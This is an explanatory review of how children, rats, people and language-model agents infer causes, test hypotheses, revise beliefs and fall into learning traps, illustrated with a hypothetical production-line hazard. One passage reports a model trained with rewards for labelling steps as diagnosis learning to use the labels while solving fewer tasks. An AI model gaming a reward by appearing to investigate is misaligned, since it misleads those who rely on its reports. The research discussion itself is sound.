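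Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a similar game with many different rules. All of them mostly proposed triples that fit their current guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most rules (73%), and about 40% of its tests went against its guess. Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on found 41% of the rules, and 12% of its tests went against its guess.

The researchers then told the models to make each new triple the opposite of the last in some respect, or to look for two complementary rules at once. Among models that reason before answering, this raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. But confirmation bias was only part of the problem, since turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though it made the model test *against* its guesses less often.

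Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar pattern in blicket tests, to which they added an XOR rule, under which two blickets cancel each other out. Asking Qwen3-32B for opposites raised its success rate from 57% to 86% with reasoning on, but lowered it from 64% to 56% with reasoning off. The scoring was lenient, because a model passed if any of its guesses over 45 turns was right. Training Qwen models on responses from the number game also improved their blicket scores, but by less than direct prompting did.

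A test that fits the current guess can still be useful. If an agent thinks that dax alone shuts down the line, running dax alone fits the guess, and a clean run is strong evidence against it. But if the agent thinks a shutdown requires both dax and fep when fep alone causes it, the agent has to run fep without dax to find the mistake, and that test goes against its guess. Wason's measure works best when the true rule is broader than the guess, a limit that Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge.

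*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) found that agents also choose poor tests when the evidence is visual. The agents started with two pictures of colored blocks, one that fit a hidden rule and one that didn't, and then designed new scenes as experiments. An agent based on GPT-5-mini solved 44.5% of the games, and its experiments gave it almost no information. People played only some of the games and solved 73.3% of those.

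### Succeeding without finding the rule

An agent can also do well at a task without learning the rule behind it. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which 100 children aged seven to ten had five minutes to open five boxes with thirteen keys. A teacher had told them to match colors, but the right key was the one whose number equaled the number of shapes on the box. Even the right key sometimes failed.

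Two thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15% then chose the right keys for new boxes. The second task is a transfer test, which uses new objects or situations where the learned rule gives the right answer and a memorized action does not. Similarly, an agent that had memorized which combinations shut down the production line could avoid every shutdown until someone installed a new module.

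Qin and colleagues then gave the problem to language models. The prompt included the false color rule and a list of the properties that keys and boxes have, but not the true rule. The model wrote candidate rules as short programs, and a Bayesian algorithm weighed them and chose which key to try. In two example runs with unreliable keys, GPT-5.2 started with colors and reached the true rule by the 14th trial in one and the 18th in the other. DeepSeek V3.2 never found it, even with reliable keys and a full description of the boxes. When models opened the boxes without finding the rule, they usually had a patchwork of explanations, much like many of the children.

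The models considered a narrow range of rules. They always tried the color rule first, whereas 21 of the children began with a key of a different color. The models then tried other simple matches, such as shape or number. The researchers never saw a model propose, for example, that the rule changes after ten attempts. Such a narrow search suits a puzzle with a simple answer, but it could make an unusual hazard hard to find. The experiment was also public before the researchers ran these tests, so the models' training data might have included it.

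### Games with undisclosed rules

Newer models have done very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players receive no instructions and have to work out what their actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge, such as how objects behave, and people can solve all of them.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Greg Kamradt reports that GPT-6 Astra scored as high as 99.9% on games the foundation does not make public. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Kamradt says the model turned each unfamiliar game into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the game's state. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

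These scores depend heavily on what the model can remember. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. A model that seems unable to infer a hazard may therefore have only forgotten what it had already worked out.

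Much smaller systems can also do well. In a competition for programs that run without internet access on limited hardware, the winner scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agents tested ideas with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, similar to the list that GX-Chen and colleagues had their model keep. Frieder attributes the score to many improvements together, so the files alone don't explain it.

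The games are still easier in one respect than learning about a real hazard, because a wrong move only makes a player less efficient. On a production line, a wrong test can cause the harm the agent is trying to avoid.

### Do models transmit knowledge or discover it?

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik compared language models to cultural technologies such as writing and libraries, which pass on what people have learned. Their argument had good support at the time, and *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites later studies that support it. In one from 2024, seventeen models performed near chance at inferring causes from correlations. The bias toward "or" rules also fits their view, if models learned it from adults' writing.

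But models can now discover causal facts that nobody has written down. In the nexiom experiment, GPT-5 could not have learned from any text which two of the four objects were nexioms in a given trial. It had to test them, and it succeeded in 46 of 48 trials. The ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence, because nobody told GPT-6 Astra what kinds of rule to consider. Yiu and colleagues allowed for this possibility by including "(yet)" in their paper's subtitle about what models cannot do.

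A narrower version of their argument is harder to dismiss. Models might work out which rule applies by choosing among kinds of rule they learned from human writing. "And" and "or" rules are both common in text, as are games where a player pushes objects or opens doors. The narrow range of rules in the box experiment and the poor results with rules that depend on order both support this view. As evidence against it, the plain version of Sonnet 4.5 often detected that a rule had changed when its prompt gave no hint that rules could change. However, a model could also have learned about changing rules from text.

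People also learn much of what they know from others, so relying on familiar kinds of rule doesn't set models apart from adults. A better comparison would be whether a model can learn from its own experience to expect a new kind of rule, as the preschool children did after seeing a machine that needed two blocks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* proposes giving an agent a memory and a series of machines, each with new object names and rules that change partway through. If the agent detected the change sooner on later machines, it would have learned something general that its designers hadn't given it. In the experiments so far, the agent's memory reset after every episode.

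## What happens when outcomes contradict what the learner already believes?

Strong beliefs slow learning from contrary outcomes and sometimes prevent it. Rats that fell ill after seeing a light didn't learn to avoid the light, and children aged three and a half didn't learn from evidence that fear causes stomach aches. Language model agents have similar trouble in familiar environments where a rule has changed. They often detect that something is wrong, but some keep repeating the failed action. Agents do better when they can run experiments or when someone tells them what has changed.

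### Rats, illness and taste

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats a drinking spout that delivered sweetened water and set off a light and a noise with each lick. They then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and shocked the feet of others. After several trials, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been made ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more than the taste.

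Both cues came before the harm every time, so the evidence against each was equally good. If rats simply learned more easily about taste, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. The rats therefore seem to have expected certain causes to go with certain harms. Several journals rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) recalls, so he and his colleagues repeated the experiment with the size and taste of food pellets and found the same pattern.

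The original experiment had no control groups, a weakness that Domjan (2015) discusses in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. In 1976, Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that illness might make rats more sensitive to any taste, and shock more sensitive to any light or sound, even if the rats had not linked a particular cue to the harm. Van Miller and Domjan found that these effects exist but are brief. A shock five minutes before the test had no effect, nor did a lithium injection six hours before it.

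Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment whose results these effects couldn't explain. Each rat had a single trial in which either a light or the taste of saccharin came before either illness or shock. The next day, each rat received the other kind of harm without the cue, so all the rats had experienced both. In a test four days later, the rats that had tasted saccharin before illness or seen the light before shock almost completely avoided their cue. Those that had seen the light before illness or tasted saccharin before shock showed no sign of learning. They could clearly detect these cues, since other rats had learned about each one from a single trial.

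Domjan and a colleague found the same pattern in one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes were still closed, so the experiment used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of light. The expectation therefore doesn't require much experience of food. Domjan thinks it has a strong genetic basis, although he counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full effect.

A tester could run a similar test on an agent by writing logs in which a heater switches on and a software update runs before every fault. The fault is a burned part in half of the logs and a corrupted file in the other half. An agent that blames the heater for the burned part and the update for the corrupted file is relying on its prior, which isn't a mistake because the logs don't show which event caused the fault. The tester would then add runs with only the heater or only the update to see whether the agent can accept that the heater corrupts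 files. Following Miller and Domjan, the tester should mention both kinds of fault in every log, because reading about a burned part might make an agent wary of heaters in general.

### When expectation and evidence disagree

Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik (1984), in *Assessment of covariation by humans and animals*, used one account to explain results like these along with studies of people. They argued that a judgment about whether two things go together depends on the strength of the learner's expectation and the strength of the current evidence:

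- If both are weak, the learner makes no judgment or has little confidence in it.
- If only the expectation is strong, the learner follows the expectation.
- If only the evidence is strong, the learner follows the evidence.
- If both are strong and agree, the learner is confident. If they disagree, the outcome depends on which is stronger, but people usually favor what they expected.

Alloy and Tabachnik concluded that people judge correlations well only when they have no relevant belief or their belief matches the facts. This doesn't mean that background beliefs make people worse at the task overall, because few experiments had compared familiar with abstract variables while keeping everything else the same, and people often judged abstract data poorly too.

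A tester could create all of these cases for an agent by changing the length of the log and the name of the module that causes the shutdowns. The name "label printer" would suggest a harmless module, while "wug" would suggest nothing. The most informative case is a long log in which the label printer causes the shutdowns. Bayes' rule, unlike Alloy and Tabachnik's account, specifies how much evidence should overcome an expectation. An agent that still trusts the label printer after one shutdown may be reasoning well, but the same answer is harder to defend after thirty shutdowns that occurred only when the printer was connected.

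### Can fear cause a stomach ache?

In *Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* (2007), Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths tested this kind of conflict in preschool children. Each child heard two stories in which an effect repeatedly followed a pair of possible causes. One cause appeared in every pair while the other changed (A and B, then C and A, then A and D). In one story, all the causes were the same kind of thing as the effect. In the other, the recurring cause was psychological, such as fear, and the effect was physical, such as a stomach ache.

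*Can Being Scared Cause Tummy Aches?* reports that children given the same form of evidence in two stories accepted the recurring cause more readily when it was the kind they expected. Children aged three and a half learned only from the story where all the causes were of the same kind. Four- and five-year-olds also learned from the other story and applied what they had learned about psychological causes to a new task, so they had changed a general belief about what can cause illness as well as their explanation of one story.

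The same evidence can have different effects depending on what the learner already believes. Suppose a child thinks that each food has a 20% chance of being a cause of stomach aches, that fear has a 1% chance, and that nothing else could be responsible. The child then has three stomach aches, each after feeling fear and eating a different food. Either fear is a cause or all three foods are. The chance that all three foods are causes is only 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the child should now be 56% sure that fear is a cause. If the same food had taken the place of fear each time, the child should be 97% sure that this food is a cause.

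The younger children may have started with a much lower prior for fear, or they may not have considered it. Three examples can't distinguish between these explanations, but more could. A child who began with a prior of 0.01% would be only 1% sure after three examples but 89% sure after seven, while a child whose hypothesis space excluded fear would never infer it, however many examples they heard.

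The same design would work for an agent. In one log, the dax would be present at every shutdown, along with a second module that differs each time. Another log would replace the dax with something that seems irrelevant, such as a particular operator being on duty. Because the pattern of evidence is the same in both logs, the difference between the agent's answers would measure the effect of its prior. Testing the agent on a new production line with different operators would then show whether it had learned that operators can matter or had only memorized one name.

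### A survival game with altered rules

Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, tested language model agents in worlds that contradict common sense. They started with Crafter, a game in which a player explores a map, gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They then changed three kinds of rule:

- Terrain: Lava may be harmless, or trees may grow near sand.
- Survival: Cows may attack, or eating a zombie may restore health.
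- Tasks: Mining stone may produce diamonds, or a table may require diamonds.

Tang and colleagues wanted worlds that were strange but playable. They added no new objects, made sure players could obtain every item and every tool had a use, and checked by computer that players could complete all 22 achievements. If one event reduced a resource such as health, another had to restore it. The world also had to contain more of each material than the tasks required.

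The experiments used seven worlds. Three changed one kind of rule, three changed two, and one changed all three kinds. The agents used a GPT-4 model from January 2024, which is far weaker than current models. Each achievement earned 1 point, and each unit of health gained or lost changed the reward by 0.1.

The table shows average rewards for three of the methods. ReAct writes down its reasoning before acting. Induction from Reflection also writes down possible rules of the game after each subgoal, and had five episodes to learn. DreamerV3, which isn't a language model, learned each world from scratch over a million steps.

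| Rules changed | ReAct | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Terrain | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Survival | 6.4 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Tasks | 5.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Terrain and survival | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Terrain and tasks | 4.8 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Survival and tasks | 1.5 | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

These three methods did worse in the altered worlds, but a fourth, which stored successful plans, improved from 8.0 to 9.5 when only the terrain changed. This contradicts Tang and colleagues' statement that every method did worse. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so the small drops may be due to chance.

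False beliefs don't fully explain the large drops. DreamerV3 started without common-sense beliefs, yet its reward fell by more than half when all three kinds of rule changed, so that world may have been harder. The world with altered survival and task rules is better evidence that false beliefs hurt performance, because DreamerV3 did nearly as well there as in the original game while ReAct's reward fell by four fifths. But DreamerV3 also had far more experience, so ReAct's drop may be due more to a lack of evidence than to old beliefs.

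Telling ReAct the rules of that world raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9. In the original game, it earned 7.9 when given the rules. Not knowing the rules was therefore a large part of the problem, but either the agent still had trouble using them or that world was harder than the original game. On its own, Induction from Reflection recovered only about 28% of the true rules, as scored by GPT-4.

Memory can preserve a false belief, as it did in the method that stored successful plans. Its reward fell from 8.0 to 1.5 when the task rules changed, a much larger drop than ReAct's. Tang and colleagues think this happened partly because the method kept no record of failed plans, which made it hard to work out the actual rules. An agent on the production line would have the same problem if its log recorded only the runs that went as planned.

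### When may an agent act on a new belief?

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps its beliefs about the environment outside the language model and revises them as evidence comes in. Each belief states that under condition C, action A will produce result Y. The system forms a new belief when an outcome contradicts a prediction or when it needs to know something before deciding what to do.

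A new belief can prompt an experiment but can't guide ordinary actions. For that, it needs supporting evidence from enough separate episodes, objects and tests:

N<sub>episodes</sub> ≥ τ<sub>episodes</sub>, N<sub>objects</sub> ≥ τ<sub>objects</sub> and N<sub>tests</sub> ≥ τ<sub>tests</sub>

Wang and colleagues set the evidence thresholds before running the benchmarks. To carry over between episodes, a belief needs evidence from at least two episodes and two sets of objects, including at least one result that didn't come from acting on the belief. If later outcomes contradict the belief, the system narrows it to the cases the remaining evidence supports, suspends it, or drops it.

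On the production line, after a single shutdown involving dax and fep, the agent could suspect the pair and plan a test, but not treat them as an established hazard. This keeps the agent from drawing too strong a conclusion from a coincidence, but the agent must also see harm more than once before it can use the belief to protect anyone.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in MiniGrid, another set of gridworlds. The agent had 24 steps to find the key to a locked door, enter the next room and lift a box. A red key matched the door but never worked. The blue key worked for the first 20 episodes and the green key for the next 20, and the agent got no notice of the switch. This setup resembles the blicket machines whose rule changed partway through a test.

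In the simplest of the three versions, the right key opened the door and the agent could then lift the box. In the "closed door" version, the agent could lift the box only if its hands were empty and the door was shut again. In the "two-step door" version, the key unlocked the door, but the agent had to put the key down before opening the door.

Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed the actions in every system. The "prior only" agent used the same model and predictor as EvoBelief but no learned rules. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, updates a memory of past events. The table shows the share of episodes each system solved before and after the switch.

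| Version | Prior only | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |
| Closed door | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| Two-step door | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |

The model could solve about half of the simple episodes using its prior, but almost none when a version included an unexpected rule. Wang and colleagues describe one closed-door episode in which a basic ReAct agent tried the red key three times, opened the door with the blue key on its fourteenth step, and then failed to lift the box three times in a row. It never tried closing the door. In the two-step version, the agent unlocked the door and spent its remaining steps trying to walk through.

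EvoBelief needed experiments to recover. When Wang and colleagues turned them off, it solved 0.4% of the episodes in the two harder versions, compared with 79% for the full system, because it never gathered enough independent evidence to confirm the important rules. In one run with experiments, the old door rule failed in episodes 21 and 22, the agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed that the green key now worked. Renaming the colors and rooms didn't remove the full system's advantage, so the system didn't rely on particular names.

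These results are weaker evidence about what the language model can infer. In MiniGrid, ordinary code formed the rules, scheduled the experiments and planned with the results, and the model that proposed actions never saw the rules. The model's unaided failures are also partly due to memory. The prior-only agent carried nothing over between episodes, so it had to discover the hidden rule within 24 steps each time and couldn't learn from the previous twenty episodes, even if it would have revised its beliefs given the evidence.

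The requirement for independent evidence made little difference here. The system solved 68% of a separate set of episodes when it could act on a rule after one supporting result, and 70% with the full requirement. Coincidences were rare because MiniGrid always gives the same result for the same action. The requirement might matter more on a production line with intermittent faults, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests instead of simple counts.

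### Computer tasks with undisclosed changes

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (September 2026) tested whether agents can adapt when familiar computer tools behave differently. The researchers started with successful solutions because they needed pairs of tasks that differed only in a condition the agent was likely to take for granted.

GPT-5.5 attempted each original task eight times. The researchers then had it list the assumptions behind the solutions and design a change that would break one of those assumptions. The instructions and the standard for success stayed the same. In one task, the agent had to create an archive containing two log files. The altered version had a hidden setting that put "raw/" in front of each file name, so a later command couldn't find the file.

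The researchers kept a pair only if the original reference solution failed in the altered environment, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the altered task in at least one of eight new attempts. GPT-5.5 also checked that every successful attempt had adapted to the change and that none of the attempts involved cheating. The final tests contained 345 pairs from three collections.

Seven models attempted each version five times. Their average success rate fell from 84% to 53% in the first collection, from 64% to 38% in the second and from 56% to 40% in the third. The table shows the results for the first collection. Its last column shows how often an agent that had just repeated a failed approach, or a trivial variation of it, did so again on the next step.

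| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Repeats again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 93% | 75% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 74% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 29% | 40% |
| Grok-4.20 | 72% | 36% | 45% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 65% | 24% | 35% |

Scores on the original tasks are an unreliable guide to adaptation, mainly when comparing models with similar scores. GPT-5.4-mini did better than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 to 13 points worse on the altered ones. Large differences in the original scores are still informative. The three weakest models on the original tasks were also the three weakest on the altered ones, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.79.

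Models can rank differently on ordinary and altered tasks partly because an agent can solve an ordinary task without checking its assumptions, which are true there. An altered task also tests what the agent does after a failure. The three models that did best on the altered tasks seldom repeated a failed approach twice in a row, while the other four did so at least a third of the time after their first repeat. This is only a correlation, but it fits the fact that two models overtook GPT-5.4-mini on the altered tasks.

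The training results are stronger evidence that a model can become more competent without becoming much better at adapting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks, which raised its success rate from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones, the model did about as well on original tasks (56%) and much better on altered ones (28%).

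Rewarding an agent for appearing to investigate was less useful. In one experiment, the model had to label each action with terms such as "diagnose" or "revise", and earned extra reward for trying new fixes after using those labels. The share of failures followed within two steps by a diagnosis or revision rose from 32% to 88%, but success on altered tasks fell from 38% to 25%. So an agent that says it is diagnosing a failure hasn't necessarily learned from it.

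The comparison may favor GPT-5.5, because the researchers dropped every change that it couldn't overcome, but they also chose the changes to break GPT-5.5's assumptions. Nearly all of the other models' attempts also involved the altered component, so the changes were relevant to them too. None of these tasks involved avoiding harm, but a similar method could produce pairs of environments in which the same step is safe in one and hazardous in the other.

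### Four causes of failure

An agent that sticks to a false belief may have failed in any of four ways. Suppose it thinks that fep alone shuts down the production line, when the true cause is dax and fep together. If the line keeps running with fep alone, that outcome contradicts the belief.

- The evidence was never met: The agent never runs fep without dax, so it never sees the clean run.
- The evidence was not noticed: The clean run is in the log, but the agent pays attention only to the shutdowns.
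- The evidence was explained away: The agent sees the clean run and blames a faulty sensor.
- The evidence was believed and not acted on: The agent concludes that the pair is the hazard but still refuses to connect fep to a line without dax.

The remedy depends on why the agent failed. An agent that never saw the evidence needs a chance to experiment, while one that believes the evidence but doesn't act on it may need clearer instructions. More experiments won't help an agent that blames every surprising result on a faulty sensor.

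*When Successful Strategies Fail* is the best of these studies for telling the causes apart. The researchers recorded whether each attempt used the altered component and whether the output revealed the change. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether the agent recognized that something was wrong, diagnosed the cause and found a way around it.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, in 81% and 80% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 79% and overcame it in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. In most of its additional failures, therefore, Grok-4.20 recognized the change but did not diagnose it.

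In one task, an agent had to build a web application, and a hidden setting prevented the application from starting. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 built the application but never launched it, so it never saw it fail to start. In another task, GPT-OSS-120B had to create three files from a table and saw that it had created four. It explained away the extra file by blaming a blank line, without opening the table, where a repeated heading was the real cause.

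Kimi-2.6 came closer to believing the evidence without acting on it. It had to restore an updated biography to a website. It recognized that the software had kept the old version, but saved that version anyway because the software had marked the conflict as resolved. The laboratory and kitchen robots in SayDo are clearer examples, since the models often identified a hazard before taking the unsafe action.

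The recorded stages don't separate the causes perfectly. An agent that invents a wrong explanation and one that has no explanation both fail to reach a diagnosis. The judge also relied on the agents' visible reasoning and actions, so an agent that noticed the change but didn't mention it could look like one that missed it. And because an attempt counted as revised only if the fix worked, an agent that tried the right kind of fix but made a mistake could look like one that didn't act.

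The researchers also told the agents about the change in advance, but not how to deal with it. This recovered an average of 72% of the lost performance in the first collection, so the agents could handle many of the changes once they knew about them. The remaining 28% reflects difficulty acting on the information, or tasks that were harder even for an agent that understood the change.

The other studies separate fewer of the causes. EvoBelief can show the effect of missing evidence because Wang and colleagues ran it with and without experiments. They also ran a version that learned rules but didn't carry out the plans based on them. It solved 57% of episodes, compared with 70% for the full system. The difference measures the effect of not acting on a belief, but the researchers imposed this failure, so it doesn't show how often a language model fails this way without intervention. Mars separates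 learning the rules from using them because Tang and colleagues also gave the rules to the agent directly. But it can't show whether an agent that didn't learn a rule missed the evidence or explained it away.

The experiments with rats and children rule out some simple explanations, because the rats could detect the light and the youngest children could learn from the same pattern of evidence when the cause was familiar. But the results don't show whether those children overlooked the connection between fear and stomach aches or noticed it and blamed the food.

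An agent is sometimes right to explain away evidence against its beliefs. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that dax is harmless by itself. It also thinks the sensor reports a shutdown in 80% of runs if dax is a hazard and in 5% of runs if it isn't. After one reported shutdown, the agent should still think there is an 86% chance that dax is harmless and the sensor made an error. After two independent reports this falls to 28%, and after three to 2%, so an agent that blames the sensor each time is ignoring the earlier reports.

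If a sensor is permanently broken, its reports aren't independent, and three of them may be no more informative than one. A reasonable agent that suspects this would check the sensor or use another one. A tester can therefore learn more by letting the agent check the sensor than by showing it the same surprising result again.

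## How does avoiding danger limit what an agent can learn?

An agent that avoids something it believes is dangerous stops getting evidence about it, so a mistaken belief in danger can last indefinitely. An agent that wrongly believes something is safe is more likely to learn of its mistake through experience, but that experience may be an accident.

A wrong test on a blicket machine wastes a few seconds. On the production line, the best way to find out whether fep is a hazard by itself is to run it without dax, but if it is, that run has an 80% chance of shutting the line down. An agent that skips the run avoids that risk but never learns whether fep is hazardous on its own.

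### The hot-stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learners who repeat what worked become biased against options that look bad at first. They call this the hot stove effect, because someone burned by a hot stove may avoid cold ones too.

Suppose a module on another line saves one hour in every clean run, and a shutdown loses three hours. The line shuts down in 10% of the runs with this module, so the module saves 0.6 hours per run on average and is worth using. An agent uses the module until the average time it has saved so far falls below zero, then stops for good.

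If the first run ends in a shutdown, the agent's average payoff is −3 and it never tries the module again. The agent also stops if its first shutdown comes on the second or third run, because the average falls to −1 or −0.33. In total, 27% of agents stop within three runs. The others can continue after one shutdown but may stop after several close together. With these payoffs, the chance of never stopping is the expected gain per run divided by the chance of a clean run, or 0.6/0.9. One agent in three therefore permanently rejects a good module.

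The opposite mistake doesn't last. If the line shuts down in 40% of the runs with the module, the module loses 0.6 hours per run on average. An agent that has a lucky start keeps using it, sees more shutdowns and eventually stops. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even when learners choose a disliked option less often rather than avoiding it completely. Most Bayesian learners in this setting also underestimate an option's value, even though they weigh their evidence correctly, because they collect less evidence about the options they dislike.

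Waiting longer before judging a module makes an agent less likely to reject a good one, but it also loses more time on a bad one. An agent that always completes four runs before judging rejects the good module 5% of the time at that point, instead of 27%. With the bad module, it loses an average of 2.4 hours over those four runs, compared with 1.3 hours for the agent that stops as soon as its average is negative. Denrell and March make the same point about slow or forgetful learners, who give good options more chances but also stay longer with poor ones.

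Language model agents sometimes overreact to one failure in a similar way. In one game in *Learn2Play Bench*, players combine gems to make more valuable ones. Claude Opus 5 tried to combine jade with opal and got worthless slag. The system that rewrote its prompt between games then added a rule never to combine gems from the second or third tier, although Opus 5 had tried only one such pair and another would have worked. Its score levelled off at 83 out of a possible 791. In a separate run with different software, Opus 5 also ruled out a broad set of combinations after a failed one and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

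The same benchmark compared how people and agents recovered from setbacks. After their scores dropped, people set a new personal best in the next game 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. However, the people in this comparison were the three highest scorers in each game, and recovering from setbacks is one way to become a high scorer.

### Rules that are too simple to correct

Avoidance can also preserve a partly correct rule. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, define a learning trap as a false belief that persists even with extensive experience. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, describe and build on Rich and Gureckis's task.

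Players meet sixteen kinds of cartoon bee, which differ in their wings, legs, antennae and pattern. They earn honey if they approach a friendly bee and get stung if they approach a dangerous one. A bee is dangerous only if it has two particular features, such as spots and antennae. Players who avoid a bee don't find out whether it was dangerous.

Only about 20% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the correct rule. About 45% avoided every bee with one of the two features, such as every spotted bee. Most people learned the rule when they saw the outcome for every bee, including the ones they avoided, so it wasn't too difficult to learn.

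Someone who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung, so the rule seems to work perfectly, even though four of the eight kinds they avoid are friendly. Likewise, an agent on the production line that never connects fep prevents every shutdown but also rejects the four harmless combinations that include fep without dax. This agent would get full marks on a safety test that counts only shutdowns.

In one of Budiono and colleagues' experiments, none of the 19 trapped players who continued alone for another 64 trials found the correct rule. Other trapped players could see the choices of a partner, which was a computer program, but not the results. About a third of them escaped when the partner followed the correct rule. When the partner instead avoided bees based on the other feature, more than 90% stayed trapped, even though this partner also approached friendly bees that the players were avoiding.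 An earlier experiment with human partners found no reliable benefit, but it included very few suitable pairs.

### Children who explored despite the cost

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, adapted this task for children. The sixteen blocks came in four types, striped or spotted and black or white, with four blocks of each type. Three types were "zaffs", which made a machine light up with a happy face and earned the player one sticker. The fourth type, for example white striped blocks, produced a sad face and lost the player two stickers. Players started with four stickers and decided whether to try each block or put it away.

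In the first study, 10% of the 42 adults learned the correct rule, while 69% settled on a rule about only color or only pattern. In the second, 70% of 64 children aged four to seven learned the correct rule, but the researchers had excluded another 31 children whose answers didn't match what they had seen.

The third study is a fairer comparison, because it didn't exclude anyone for inconsistent answers. It included 64 children and 45 adults, who played for small cash bonuses instead of stickers.

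| Group | Zaffs tried | Tried a block they expected to be costly | Final stickers or stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4 to 5 | 89% | 76% | 8.8 |
| Ages 6 to 7 | 77% | 29% | 10.5 |
| Adults | 70% | 6% | 11.2 |

Both groups of children were more likely than adults to learn the correct rule, and the youngest did best. Children and adults made similar predictions about unfamiliar blocks, so the children didn't seem to expect better results than adults did. But they were more willing to try a block that they thought would lose them stickers. Learning the rule depended most on trying the two types of zaff that shared a color or pattern with the block that lost stickers. Once Liquin and Gopnik accounted for how many blocks each person tried, age made no clear difference to learning.

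The youngest children learned the most but earned the least, so the adults' caution wasn't simply a mistake. Trying a type of block for the first time is worth risking two stickers if the chance that it is a zaff is more than one in three, because the player can then use the other three blocks of that type. For the last block of a type, the chance has to be more than two in three. Adults who were fairly sure that a block would lose them stickers had good reason to avoid it, but those who thought this only somewhat more likely than not gave up useful information by doing so. The children's advantage in learning also became unreliable when the questions were about blocks of a new color.

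A fourth study tested whether the evidence or the learner explained the difference in learning. Children and adults each received the kind of evidence that the other group had generated, and each group then learned like the other. In the earlier experiments on machines that needed two blocks, by contrast, adults and children drew different conclusions from the same trials.

### Do language models fall into learning traps?

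No published experiment appears to give language models an approach-or-avoid task like these. The closest test is a hiring game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over 40 rounds, a model filled jobs such as doctor and janitor with applicants from four invented groups. After each choice, it learned whether that hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

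Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group was in particular kinds of job, on a scale from 0 to 2. Fair random hiring scored 0.25, people scored 0.84 and the leading models averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. The groups ended up in different jobs in each run of the game, so the models had mostly formed these preferences from a few early results and not from the names.

This shows that models can explore too little to correct a false impression. But the models were mainly repeating successes rather than avoiding harm, and their choices didn't reduce the number of successful hires because every applicant was equally good. A model told only to maximize successful hires therefore had little reason to try other groups. Asking the models to value diversity reduced the sorting most reliably.

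*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a related problem in tasks where a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The models didn't adjust how much they explored to how much they could learn, and they explored too little when uncertainty made information most valuable. An agent with this habit would be prone to learning traps, but confirming this would require an experiment with real penalties.

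### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Rare hazards produce the opposite error. If a combination shuts the line down in 1% of runs, there is an 82% chance that twenty runs will all finish without a shutdown. An agent can easily conclude that the combination is safe, but by the rule of three, those runs rule out only shutdown rates above about 15%.

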